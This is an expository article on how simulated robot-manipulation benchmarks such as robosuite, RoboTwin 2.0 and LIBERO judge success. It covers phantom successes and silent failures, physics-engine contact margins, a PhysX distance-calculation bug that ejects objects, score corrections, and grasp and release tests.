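# How Simulated Robot Benchmarks Test for Success, and When the Test and the Task Disagree

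## How a simulator decides that a robot has succeeded

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as picking up a cup or opening a drawer. Researchers do much of this work in simulation, where a program calculates how the robot and the things around it would move. Trials on physical robots are expensive and hard for another laboratory to reproduce, whereas anyone can download a simulated kitchen and run the same trials in it. A simulated benchmark is a shared set of manipulation tasks. Each task has an instruction in ordinary language and a short rule, written by hand in code, that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Laboratories rank their robot-control programs by the share of attempts that the rules accept. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this share as the primary metric for comparing such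 programs in simulation, and notes that the reliability of the rules has received less attention.

### The simulated world and the attempt

The core of a simulator is a physics engine, which holds a complete numerical description of the scene called the simulator state. The state includes the position, orientation and speed of every object, the angle of every robot joint, and which bodies are touching. The engine updates the state in small increments called physics steps, each typically covering 2 to 4 milliseconds of simulated time.

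The program that controls the robot is called the policy, and it is now usually a trained neural network. It turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. The simulator advances the physics in steps much shorter than the time between actions. In robosuite, an open-source toolkit of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy takes 20 actions a second by default, so each action lasts 50 milliseconds and spans roughly 12 to 25 physics steps.

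An episode (or rollout) is one attempt at a task, from a starting scene to a verdict or a time limit. The success check is code that uses the simulator's state to label the episode a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of episodes labeled successes.

Such a check needs no guesswork, because the quantities it compares are already in the computer's memory. On a physical robot, they have to be estimated from sensors. In *PLANRL* (2024), for example, a real arm learned to lift a foam block, and the detector inferred a grasp from the gripper alone. If the fingers had stopped moving and were wider apart than commanded, something was presumably between them. The detector registered a success once the hand had risen 2 cm with the grasp intact, without measuring the block's position.

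A real robot's object positions have to be estimated, and estimates from camera images can be wrong. *An Open-source Recipe for Building Simulated Robot Manipulation Benchmarks* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes moving a policy from their simulated benchmark ManiSkill2 to a real arm. The policy needed the object's position and orientation, which the simulator had supplied exactly. On the real arm, the researchers had to estimate them from camera images, and they did so only at the start and at the first grasp to limit errors. After that they calculated the object's position from the hand's, assuming that the object did not shift in the grip. If a cube slipped out halfway, the calculation would still place it in the hand. A success check on a real robot faces the same difficulty. For this reason, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 150 methods for judging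 robot behaviour, marks the true-or-false test of a final state as "simulation only".

### One complete check: lifting a cube

The simplest task in robosuite puts a cube on a table in front of one arm. The documentation page robosuite's *Environments* gives the goal as lifting the cube "above a certain height". With the toolkit's default settings, and with 4 cm as the height, a whole episode looks like this in plain pseudocode:

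```
put the cube at a random place on the table
repeat 1000 times:
    action = policy(observation)
    advance the physics by 1/20 of a second, applying the action

    cube_height  = height of the cube's centre
    table_height = height of the table top
    success      = cube_height > table_height + 0.04     (metres)

    reward = 1 if success, otherwise 0
```

The check is the single line with the "greater than" sign. It compares two heights and uses no information about the robot, so a cube that bounced above the required height would count as a success, just like one that the gripper carried there.

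The documentation doesn't say how high the block must be lifted. The 4 cm figure comes from *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), whose experiments used this task and required the robot to grasp the block and lift it 4 cm from the table. *Basic Manipulation*, a beginner's exercise for another simulator, SAPIEN, has nearly the same line of code with the same number. The cube in that exercise is 4 cm wide, so its centre starts 2 cm above the table, and the exercise accordingly describes the goal as a lift of 2 cm. The 2020 experiments used a 5 cm block. If their 4 cm also referred to the height of the centre, the underside had to clear the table by only 1.5 cm. Comparing two published success rates on "lifting" therefore requires looking up the height, and the point on the object from which the code measures it, in the version of the code that produced each result.

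The loop always runs 1,000 times, or 50 simulated seconds. According to robosuite's documentation, its episodes do not stop when the check becomes true. The value can turn true, turn false when the cube falls, and turn true again. Other benchmarks, such as RoboEval, which includes two-armed tasks, end the episode at the first success.

### Contact, grasp, position and time

Most checks are longer than one line, but they are built from a small set of predicates, which are tests on the simulator state that return true or false. Contact predicates test whether the physics engine reports that two named bodies are touching, perhaps with more than a set force. Grasp predicates test whether the gripper is holding the object or has let go. Position predicates test distances, heights and angles, and time predicates test how long the other conditions have lasted.

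Programmers join these parts with "and", so all of them must be true at once. RoboVerse's cube-stacking task, *stack_cube*, counts as done when the red cube is on top of the green one to within half a cube's size, the red cube is not moving, and the robot is not grasping it. Without the last condition, a robot could pass while still holding the cube in place.

All four kinds of test appear in the lifting check that *RoboMorpher* (2026) used for robots with two arms:

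```
counter = 0
at every physics step:
    if  the object's centre is higher than 0.9 m
    and it is at least 0.03 m above the height where it first settled
    and both fingers of one gripper touch it with their inner surfaces
    and those fingers press from opposing sides, with at least 0.5 N each
    and that gripper passes a test for being closed on the object:
        counter = counter + 1
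    otherwise:
        counter = 0
    success = (counter has reached 15)
```

A single failed condition resets the counter to zero. The arm that holds the object may change during the count, but one finger from each of two grippers does not count as a grasp. This test is far stricter than robosuite's, since a bouncing cube would fail it at once. However, the conditions must hold for only 15 steps, which is 0.06 seconds at the simulator's 250 physics steps a second and barely longer than one action at robosuite's default rate. The object may also tilt to any angle, and one arm is enough to hold it.

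Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of states that a check accepts, so it can exclude bad attempts but may also exclude good ones. For lifting a pot with two handles, robosuite's documentation again describes a single comparison, which requires the pot to be more than 10 cm above the table. RoboEval's *Lift Pot* also requires a height of 10 cm, measured from where the pot started, but adds that the pot must stay within 20° of vertical and must not touch the cabinets on either side. Even with these added conditions, the check doesn't test whether the robot is holding the handles, although the task description calls for a grasp on both.

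### Three uses of one verdict

Scoring a benchmark is the most visible use of a success check. Training also uses the same true-or-false result in two ways, so an error in it can affect more than leaderboard scores.

The first of these is filtering. Many policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and human operators produce them slowly, so researchers generate them with programs. A scripted expert, a hand-programmed controller with access to the simulator state, attempts the task many times, and only the attempts that pass the success check go into the training set. Wan and colleagues list filtering demonstrations among the standard uses of automatic judgements. Some of these pipelines generate the check as well. *AnyTask* (2025), a framework that generates tasks and data automatically, has a language model write the success check from a task description and a list of objects. In its example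 of picking up an apple, the check ends with `return success_grasping & success_lifting`, which requires both the grasp and the lift to succeed.

The second is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In robosuite, the function that decides success also supplies the plain version of the reward, which is zero until the check is true. *PLANRL*'s foam-block detector was likewise the only source of reward for its real arm. Policies struggle to learn from a reward they almost never receive, so many systems add smaller rewards for intermediate steps. *FOCUS* (2026) lists all the reward terms for a cube-lifting task: one with weight 10 for bringing the hand near the cube, one with weight 8 for opening and closing the gripper at the right distance, one with weight 15 that uses a height test at 0.04 m, and several more for raising the cube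 further and carrying it to a goal. The list also includes a term named `success_rate` with a weight of 0.0000000000000001, which is too small to affect learning and is presumably there so that the success rate is logged.

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In scoring, it makes the score slightly wrong. In filtering, a bad attempt that passes becomes a training example to imitate, and a good attempt that fails is discarded. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives reward for whatever the check accepts, so training pushes it to repeat that behavior even when the verdict is wrong.

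### Where the check and the task part ways

Both the check and the task can be written as sets, which allows the errors to be defined exactly. The simulator states that pass the check form its acceptance region. For the robosuite cube, this region contains every state in which the cube's centre is more than 4 cm above the table, whatever the arm is doing. The task is the set of all executions, or ways of carrying out the instruction, that a person would accept after reading it and looking at the scene.

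States and executions are different things, and the benchmark's timing rule connects them. In the protocol that Song and colleagues describe, an episode ends in success at the first state that the check accepts, and in failure if the time limit comes first. The check therefore accepts an execution whenever any state along it, up to the limit, lies in the acceptance region. Call the set of executions accepted in this way *A*, and the set that a reader of the instruction would accept *T*. If the check were perfect, *A* and *T* would be the same set. Otherwise there are two regions of disagreement:

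- Executions in *A* but not in *T* are phantom successes. The check accepts the episode although the robot did not carry out the instruction.
- Executions in *T* but not in *A* are silent failures. The robot carried out the instruction and the check rejects the episode.

Song and colleagues, who introduced both terms, illustrate them with two tasks. In one, the robot is told to shake a bottle, but the check reports success once the robot has lifted it 3 cm off the table, even without shaking it. In the other, the robot must pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the check reports failure if the bottles are not at the centre of the table, a condition missing from the instruction. Both errors depend on what the robot has done when the check reports its result, so the first case is a phantom success even if the robot would have shaken the bottle had the episode continued.

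In robosuite's pot-lifting task, the stated goal is for two arms to take a handle each and lift the pot together while keeping it level. The success check tests only the pot's height, but the reward function in the same file gives nothing if the pot tilts more than 30°. If one arm lifted the pot by one handle and left it hanging at a steeper angle, the lift would count as a success but receive no reward.

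The definitions also fix how the errors enter a success rate. The measured rate counts the episodes in both *A* and *T*, plus the phantom successes. The rate one would like to know counts the episodes in both, plus the silent failures. Subtracting one from the other leaves

measured rate − true rate = share of phantom successes − share of silent failures.

Phantom successes and silent failures can cancel out in the success rate. If 10 episodes in 100 are phantom successes and another 10 are silent failures, the success rate is exactly right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. How often each error occurs also depends on the policy. A flawed check doesn't affect the score of a policy that never reaches the states where the check and the task disagree, but it can substantially change the score of one that often does, so using the same check for both can make the comparison unfair.

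The boundary of *T* is not exact. "Pick up the apple" does not specify how high to lift it, and any threshold is partly a convention. The *AnyTask* example handles this by rewording the task to fit the code. Its check requires a lift of half the robot's reach, about 40 cm, and the model's output includes a rewritten instruction that specifies exactly that lift. This is a legitimate way to bring the two sets closer together, provided that the policy receives the new wording.

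Benchmark designers test their checks, usually by running a demonstration. Gu and colleagues programmed solutions with full knowledge of the simulated scene to make sure that ManiSkill2's tasks were feasible. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, keeps a starting scene for evaluation only if the scripted expert passes the check in it. A correct demonstration that passes is one execution in both *A* and *T*, so it proves that the two sets overlap. It gives no information about the rest of either set, because the expert follows the route its programmer had in mind, and often the same programmer wrote the check with that route in mind. If the expert always shakes the bottle and always brings both bottles to the centre, running it will not show that the check passes without shaking or fails when the bottles are elsewhere. Trained policies stop halfway, drop things and find other routes,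 so they reach states where nobody has compared the check with the instruction.

One easy improvement is to also test the rule on an execution that should fail. *DexEngine* (2026), a system that converts recordings of people handling objects into robot data, evaluates a scene only if the reference motion passes the scene's rule and an object frozen at its starting position fails it. This removes any rule that a robot could satisfy by doing nothing. In a bottle-shaking task, however, it would still allow a rule that accepts a bottle lifted 3 cm and never shaken, because the expert's shaken bottle passes that rule and a bottle left standing on the table fails it.

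## Contact tests: what a physics engine counts as touching

Contact predicates depend on what the physics engine counts as touching. The engine computes contacts from simplified shapes, and it can list a contact while there is still a gap between the surfaces. Most widely used benchmarks run on one of two engines. RoboTwin 2.0 uses NVIDIA's PhysX. MuJoCo runs robosuite and LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks with instructions in ordinary language.

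### From shapes to contact points

A simulated object usually has two geometries: a detailed one for the camera images and a simpler one, called the collision shape, for the physics. The first use that NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* lists for collision shapes is finding where rigid objects touch. Most collision shapes are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points of the shape stays inside it. Engines have fast algorithms for measuring the distance between convex shapes.

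According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, MuJoCo replaces a non-convex mesh with its convex hull, the shape of a film wrapped tightly around it. This would seal the opening of a basket, so the designer has to build the basket from convex pieces to keep it open. One of RoboTwin 2.0's baskets has 54 such pieces and one of its cans has 22, so the can touches the basket if any of the 1,188 pairs of can and basket pieces touch.

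At every physics step, the engine does the following:

1. It discards pairs of shapes that are too far apart to touch. A scene with 100 shapes has 4,950 pairs, and a quick comparison of the boxes or spheres around them rules out most.
2. For each remaining pair, it calculates a signed distance, which is positive if the shapes are apart, zero if they just touch and negative if they overlap. Overlaps occur because the simulated world moves in jumps. A fingertip moving at half a metre per second covers 2 mm in a 4 ms step, so it can be outside a bell at one step and inside it at the next. The amount of overlap is the penetration depth.
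3. If the distance is below a set margin, it creates one or more contact points, each with a position, a direction and a distance.
4. The solver, the part of the engine that calculates forces, works out how hard the bodies push on each other at these points. The push over one step is an impulse, which is the force multiplied by the length of the step.

A success check can read the list of contact points, the impulses, or both.

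A physics engine can register a contact between two bodies that aren't touching. In PhysX, every shape has a contact offset, and contact points appear once two shapes are closer than the sum of their offsets. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* gives a default offset of 2 cm, so two bodies have contact points between them once they are less than 4 cm apart. The solver may not apply any significant force at these points. The margin lets the solver increase the force gradually, because an abrupt force would make the simulation jitter unless the time steps were tiny. A separate setting, the rest offset, determines how far apart two bodies settle. A positive value leaves a permanent gap under an object at rest.

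Margins differ between simulators, even those built on the same engine. SAPIEN, which runs PhysX for RoboTwin 2.0, sets each shape's contact offset to 1 cm. NVIDIA's Omniverse platform by default lets the simulation choose the offset based on the shape's size. A contact predicate copied from one simulator to another may therefore accept a different gap.

MuJoCo splits the margin into two settings, margin and gap. When two shapes are closer than the margin, the solver can generate a contact force. When the distance is between the margin and the sum of margin and gap, the engine lists the contact but marks it inactive and applies no force. At greater distances, it lists nothing. A check that only searches the list for two names would therefore count inactive contacts too. MuJoCo also now adds the two shapes' margins, where it used to take the larger one. Two shapes with margins of 5 mm each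 used to generate force from 5 mm apart and now do so from 10 mm, which is another reason to record the engine version with a success rate.

### Three contact predicates

The loosest predicate is true when any contact point exists between two bodies, which happens as soon as they come within the margin, even if they never touch. A programmer can tighten it by checking the distance stored with each point. According to NVIDIA's *PxContact* (2025), PhysX stores this distance as a "separation", which is negative when the bodies penetrate. Requiring a separation under half a millimetre, for example, would rule out most of the air gap and still accept bodies at rest, if their rest offset is zero.

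Another option is to require a minimum force. A fingertip hovering motionless above a bell exerts none, so a force threshold excludes it. The right threshold depends on the contact being tested. *RoboMorpher*'s lifting check requires 0.5 N from each finger, which suits a grip. That threshold would be too high to detect RoboTwin 2.0's can standing on a table, because the can weighs 10 grams and presses down with only about 0.1 N. Units can also cause errors, because PhysX reports impulses rather than forces. A force of 0.5 N over a 4 ms step is an impulse of 0.002 newton-seconds. If someone halves the step without changing the impulse threshold, the check requires twice the force.

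PhysX can also apply a force threshold itself and report only the stronger contacts. However, when a moving body touches several fixed objects at once, PhysX adds up the forces before comparing them with the threshold. If the total exceeds the threshold, it reports all of those contacts, including any that would have been too weak alone.

The third approach combines contact with relative position. LIBERO's "On" predicate, which tests whether one thing is on another, works this way. RoboVerse, which rewrote LIBERO's checks for its own platform, describes the logic, which in pseudocode is:

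```
On(object, other object):
    the first object is above the other
    and the two are in contact
    and the two line up horizontally

On(object, marked region):
    the region is under the object
    and the object touches the thing that the region belongs to
    (for a region of the table itself, being inside it is enough)
```

RoboVerse compared its version of LIBERO's function with the original on recorded demonstrations of all 130 tasks and found no disagreement. This is good evidence that the logic is correct for the states that occur in demonstrations.

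Each condition rules out a different mistake. If the test checked only contact, a bowl leaning against the side of a plate would pass, and if it checked only height and alignment, a bowl hovering over the plate would pass. Together the three conditions come close to the ordinary meaning of "on", which is that the plate carries the bowl's weight, but none of them measures weight. A robot can satisfy all three by lowering a bowl until it touches the plate, without letting go of the bowl. The test can also fail objects that most people would say are on the plate. A small object resting near the rim of a wide plate can fail the alignment condition, and a cup standing on a napkin on the plate fails the contact condition.

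### Bells, clocks and staplers pressed from above

The loosest predicate can inflate scores in three RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, "click bell", "click alarmclock" and "press stapler", which require the robot to press something with its gripper. Song and colleagues found that the success checks count a press as soon as the engine lists a contact point, which can happen while the gripper is still as much as 2 cm away. They don't trace the gap to a setting, but 2 cm is exactly the sum of two of SAPIEN's contact offsets, so the margin is the likely cause.

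The benchmark ends the episode at the first success, so later steps cannot correct the mistake. A fingertip descending at 10 cm per second takes 0.2 seconds, or 50 physics steps, to cross the last 2 cm. The benchmark records a success at the start of that interval, whether the policy would have gone on to ring the bell or stopped in mid-air.

To separate them, Song and colleagues let each policy continue past the original verdict and scored the same episode with a repaired check, which requires the gripper to touch the bell. They compared five policies, including three that responded very differently to "click bell":

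- LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with its actions, kept all its successes.
- X-VLA, which maps camera images and an instruction to actions, fell from 95% to 20%.
- π0.5, a model of the same general kind from the company Physical Intelligence, kept none of its successes. It stopped above the bell and never touched it.

The original check therefore did not distinguish a policy that always completed its credited presses from one that never did. However, X-VLA's loss of 75 percentage points on one task lowers its average across RoboTwin 2.0's 50 tasks by only 1.5 points.

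Across the five policies, presses without contact account for 92 of the 205 verdicts that the repaired checks changed on RoboTwin 2.0, more than any other cause. LingBot-VA has 6 of them and the others have between 19 and 24 each, but these counts don't rank the policies, because the published percentages imply that LingBot-VA ran roughly 260 episodes and each of the others a little over 1,000. LingBot-VA's 6 must come from the alarm clock and the stapler, since it lost nothing on the bell.

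### Contacts that do not exist

In the press tasks, the engine works as designed, but its output is not enough to support the check's result. Sometimes the engine itself is wrong. In one episode of RoboTwin 2.0's "place can basket", LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

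Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, call such an event a contact artifact, meaning that an object starts moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot's own contact can explain. It doesn't fit the definition of a silent failure, because the check correctly records that the can is outside the basket, and the error is in the simulated physics. Video is little help in detecting it, because the launch takes 4 ms and falls between two camera frames.

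To find these events, the researchers built SimuGuard, a tool that runs inside a benchmark's own evaluation program. At every physics step, it records the commands sent to the robot's joints, the position and velocity of every body, and all contacts with their impulses and depths. It then flags an event in three stages:

1. The object touched something in the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4 ms step. Within 240 ms it must also travel 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
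2. The object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times what it would have gained by falling from its earlier height. This removes ordinary drops. On "put bottles dustbin", where the robot drops bottles into a bin, it removed all 20 flags.
3. The peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of anything the robot was pushing against the object. This removes bread that moves quickly because the robot has shoved its basket.

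Five robotics engineers reviewed clips from "place can basket" and judged 37 of the 40 events flagged by the detector physically implausible, but none of 20 unflagged events chosen to be difficult. The detector was much less reliable on two other benchmarks that use PhysX. Only 26% of the checked flags were real on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo, so the researchers relied on human review for those scores.

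A flag doesn't show that the artifact determined the episode's outcome, so SimuGuard tests this by replaying the episode from its starting scene with the recorded joint commands. The replay matches the original bit for bit. It has to start from the beginning because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state in which bodies are touching, and trajectories restored that way drift apart by millimetres to centimetres. The researchers can then repeat the replay and change one parameter a tenth of a second before the artifact, so any difference in the outcome comes from that change.

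The most informative parameter was the maximum speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies. Capping it at 1 metre per second turned 18 of the 21 "place can basket" failures that contained an artifact into successes. Making the object ten times heavier fixed 14 of them, and giving the solver more iterations fixed 12. These results suggested that the failures came from the way PhysX removes an overlap, but did not explain why the bodies overlapped in the first place.

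### A threshold in the distance calculation

In 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces of can and basket that PhysX reported as overlapping were actually typically 15 mm apart. Across all 99 artifacts on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm.

The error starts in GJK, a standard algorithm (named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi) that PhysX uses to find the closest points of two convex pieces. GJK closes in on the answer through a series of points, segments and triangles. A triangle with practically no area would cause rounding problems, so PhysX discards it and continues with one of its edges. For a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c*, version 5.3.1 does this when

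|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012, with lengths in metres.

The quantity between the bars is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm, it is 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.000324, and its square is 0.000000105, which is under the threshold. PhysX therefore treats a triangle almost 2 cm across as if it had no area. The threshold is the same for objects of any size, and the pieces that make up a thin basket wall are small enough to fall below it.

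Once PhysX has discarded a valid triangle, the search can stop early and return points that are not the closest. The engine may then choose a face on the far side of one of the pieces and measure the distance from there. The result is negative, and its size equals the real gap plus the thickness of the piece. The solver treats this as a deep overlap and removes it within one step. Moving an object 21.5 mm in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the change of 4.4 metres per second that the researchers measured.

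PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, but SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still contain PhysX 5.3.1. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. Version 5.3.1 reproduced all 24. With the newer threshold, the 20 false contacts disappeared and the 4 real ones kept their depth, which is strong evidence that the old threshold caused the false contacts.

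Stricter contact tests would not catch this kind of false contact. Its separation is negative and its impulse is large, so it would pass tests of both distance and force.

### How much the ejections cost

Most of the artifacts occur in five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks that involve thin-walled containers, either baskets or stacks of bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contain an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. For HyVLA, a policy that maps images and instructions to actions, 6 of 10 failures on the five tasks contain an artifact, compared with none of its 38 failures on six other tasks.

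The engine error also causes some of the scripted expert's failures, which leads the benchmark to discard usable test scenes. In LingBot-VA's runs on "place can basket", RoboTwin 2.0 skipped 22 starting scenes because the expert had failed in them, and 16 of those failed attempts contained an artifact. With the separation speed capped, 13 of the 22 attempts passed.

The researchers also changed the constant inside SAPIEN's copy of PhysX and ran the policies again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 with the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. A larger comparison with HyVLA gives firmer evidence. HyVLA's successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. The repair doesn't seem to make tasks easier in general, since on 39 other tasks LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780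 with it and 721 times without it.

### Correcting a score without repairing the engine

A laboratory that cannot change the engine has to decide what to do with the episodes SimuGuard flags for artifacts. In the original runs on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. SimuGuard flagged 40 of the failures and 19 of the successes, leaving 197 unflagged successes. A flagged episode can succeed if, for example, an ejected can lands back in the basket. If all 59 flagged episodes would have failed in a correct engine, the true success rate is 197/260, or 75.8%. If all would have succeeded, it is 256/260, or 98.5%. The true rate lies between these limits as long as no unflagged episode would have changed, an assumption that can fail if the detector misses an artifact.

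Choosing a single number inside the interval takes a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues compare four choices:

| Score | What happens to flagged episodes | What it assumes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Counted as recorded | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Recorded commands run again with the separation speed capped around the artifact | The policy would have acted the same way without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
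| Exclusion | Dropped | Flagged episodes are as hard as the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes | Replaced, along with all the others, by new attempts with the cap always on | The cap changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The choice decides which policy is ahead. HyVLA leads by about 7 points in the reported score, and LingBot-VA leads by 2 under exclusion.

The last row is the easiest to reject. With the cap on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate on "place object basket" dropped from 90% to 50%. Only 2 of the 20 original episodes had contained an artifact, so the cap had evidently changed the task itself.

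Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score because it uses each episode's own evidence and corrects in both directions: 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 flagged failures became successes, and 10 of its 19 flagged successes became failures. As a control, they applied the same cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed. But the replay score rests on a strong assumption. After an ejection, the policy sees that the can is gone and reacts, and the replay repeats those reactions in a scene where the can is still in the basket. Results from the repaired engine suggest that this makes the score too low, since LingBot-VA reached 98% and HyVLA 97%, much closer to the exclusion scores than to the replay scores. Exclusion won't always come so close, because artifacts could just as well concentrate in the hardest scenes.

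### Softer contacts in MuJoCo

MuJoCo benchmarks show far fewer ejections. SimuGuard found artifacts in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes with the π0.5 policy, and in 5 of 300 episodes with the XR-1 policy on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks. None of the objects moved faster than 1.6 metres per second, compared with a top speed of almost 22 in RoboTwin 2.0. Excluding these episodes raises the LIBERO score from 95.2% to 95.5% and the RoboCasa score from 61.7% to 62.7%.

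Part of the explanation is how each engine corrects an overlap. PhysX pushes the bodies apart within one step, while MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and spreads the correction over several steps. Zhou and colleagues tested this by placing the same can at 300 positions in the same basket, nearly all of them with a real overlap, and letting go. PhysX with RoboTwin 2.0's settings threw the can out of place in 91% of cases, and MuJoCo with its default settings did so in 5%. MuJoCo's softness is adjustable, and when the researchers shortened its time constant for contacts from 20 ms to 8 ms, the share rose to 42%.

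LIBERO has a different contact problem. Of its 2,000 stored starting scenes, 650 place objects partly inside the floor or the table, as much as 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.8 metres per second, but they come to rest before the policy takes its first action, and the overlap hardly affects the score. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and in 94.8% of the others.

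## Grasp and release tests: whether the robot is holding the object

A robot can touch an object with both fingers without holding it. Lecture slides from the University of Bonn define grasping as applying forces at a set of contact points to restrain an object. A two-fingered gripper must apply opposing forces so that it doesn't push the object away, and those forces together must support the object's weight.

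MotrixSim's *Grasp Contact Mechanics Benchmark*, a test for a physics simulator, sets out the balance for an object clamped from the sides. The horizontal pushes of the two fingers cancel, so only friction holds the object up, and the vertical friction has to equal the weight. Friction at each finger cannot exceed the finger's push *N* times the friction coefficient *μ*. For an object of mass *m*, the fingers must therefore satisfy

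2 × *μ* × *N* ≥ *m* × *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity.

NVIDIA's *Joint Parameter Tuning Example* calculates the grip force needed for a commercial gripper that can hold 5 kg at a friction coefficient of 0.3. The fingers have to press with about 166 N in total, or 83 N each. By the same formula, a 300-gram mug needs 5 N from each finger.

Benchmarks tend to use simple tests of whether the robot is holding the object. A more direct check would add up the vertical forces between the gripper and the object and compare the sum with the object's weight. But the two are equal only while the object is held still, and simulated contact forces can jump from one physics step to the next.

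### Four tests for a grasp

Four widely used platforms each read something different:

```
robosuite:     the left finger pad touches the object
               and the right finger pad touches the object

ManiSkill3:    at each of the two fingers,
               the contact force is at least 0.5 N
               and points within 85° of the finger's opening direction

RLBench:       the object is on the gripper's list of grasped objects

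RoboTwin 2.0:  the last gripper command is below 0.2
               (0 = fully closed, 1 = fully open)
```

The default rule in robosuite's *Environment* documentation has no condition on force, direction or height. It therefore accepts a box that the gripper is pressing against the table with both fingertips, as long as the pads touch the box. It also accepts a plate lying across two open fingers. That may be good enough if the instruction is to lift the plate, but the robot has not grasped it.

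ManiSkill3, the successor to ManiSkill2, also checks the force and angle of contact. The numbers above are the defaults in its code for the Panda, a common research arm. A block squeezed straight between the fingers pushes each finger in its opening direction, at an angle of 0°. The plate pushes the fingers straight down, at 90° to that direction, so it fails the angle check.

The 85° limit is lenient. If the gripper presses down on a box while trying to close, the fingertips drag inward across the lid and friction pushes them outward. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the lid's combined force on each fingertip is about 73° from the opening direction, so the pinned box passes. A heavy bottle lying in the gap between two open fingers can also pass, because it pushes them apart as well as down. The force threshold also allows weak grips. At that friction, two fingers pressing with 0.5 N each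 can carry only about 30 grams, so the test can accept a grip on a 300-gram mug that would slip as soon as the arm rose.

RLBench, a benchmark from 2019, avoids the physics of gripping. It is built on PyRep, a programming library for the CoppeliaSim simulator. One PyRep function attaches a named object to the hand if a sensor in the gripper detects it, and another lists the objects currently grasped. An object wedged against one finger can therefore count as grasped, even if the fingers could never have lifted it. But an object scooped up by open fingers does not count as grasped, because the attachment happens only when the gripper closes.

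Attaching the object to the gripper was a practical choice. A reply in *Object Grasping through python*, a thread on the forum of CoppeliaSim's maker, recommends this unless realism is needed, because good results are hard to get from simulated gripping. In Habitat 2.0, a 2021 simulator of household tasks, a "magical grasp" also moved the closest object within 15 cm into the gripper. AI Habitat's *RearrangeGraspManager class* describes the hold as a ball joint between robot and object, with a separate test for whether the object has moved too far from the hand.

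In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) rebuilt Habitat's household tasks with physically simulated gripping. They found that the collision shapes of the kitchen drawers and the fridge had no handles, which Habitat's "magical grasp" had not needed. With the handles added and the magical grasp removed, picking up objects became so hard to learn that they trained a separate policy for each object.

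### Testing for release

Placing tasks also need to test that the robot has let go. Programmers often write this test as "not grasping", but negating a strict grasp test gives a loose release test. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, holding RoboTwin 2.0's 10-gram can takes only about 0.17 N from each finger. A gripper holding it with 0.3 N would fail ManiSkill3's grasp test, so under a "not grasping" check the can would count as released while it hung in the air. If robosuite's rule were negated, an object would count as released as soon as one pad lost contact, even if it was still hooked on the other finger.

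RoboTwin 2.0 avoids this by using two thresholds. According to Song and colleagues, its checks read the last commanded gripper value. A release requires a value above 0.8 and a grasp requires one below 0.2, so anything in between counts as neither.

The command to close is the same for a mug and a pencil, which gives it an advantage over the position of the fingers. Fingers that hold a wide mug stay far apart, so their position alone cannot distinguish a firm grip from an empty, half-open hand. But the command does not show whether the fingers have had time to close or whether anything is between them.

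Using the command also makes the verdict depend on something outside the simulated physics. Two scenes can match in every position, speed and contact and still receive different verdicts because their last commands differed. Zhou and colleagues found that reproducing the physics in SimuGuard's replays was not enough to reproduce RoboTwin 2.0's verdicts, so SimuGuard also has to restore the commanded opening at every step.

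### A mouse in the air and a cup on its coaster

In RoboTwin 2.0's "place object stand" task, the robot has to put an object on a stand. The check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have been commanded open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object is touching the stand.

Song and colleagues tested this with a computer mouse. Their program used the benchmark's own motions to grasp the mouse, carry it over the stand and raise it, then commanded the gripper to open. The check was false before the command and true one physics step (4 ms) later. In that time, a finger opening at 10 cm per second would move only 0.4 mm. The episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

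The same thing happens in other tasks. In "place mouse pad", the check passes while the robot is holding the mouse above the mat, and in "stamp seal" it passes before the seal has touched anything.

Checking the gripper command can also fail a completed task. In "place empty cup", the check returns failure while the gripper command is 0.7, even if the cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has moved away. Grasp checks have the same problem. A policy that commands 0.3 may already be pressing firmly on a wide object, because the object stops the fingers long before they reach that position, but the check doesn't count this as a grasp.

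How often this happens depends on the form of a policy's output. If a policy only commands "fully open" or "fully closed", its output never falls between the thresholds. A policy that outputs continuous values can complete the task and still score zero because its output stops slightly short of an extreme, even though this difference has no effect on the cup.

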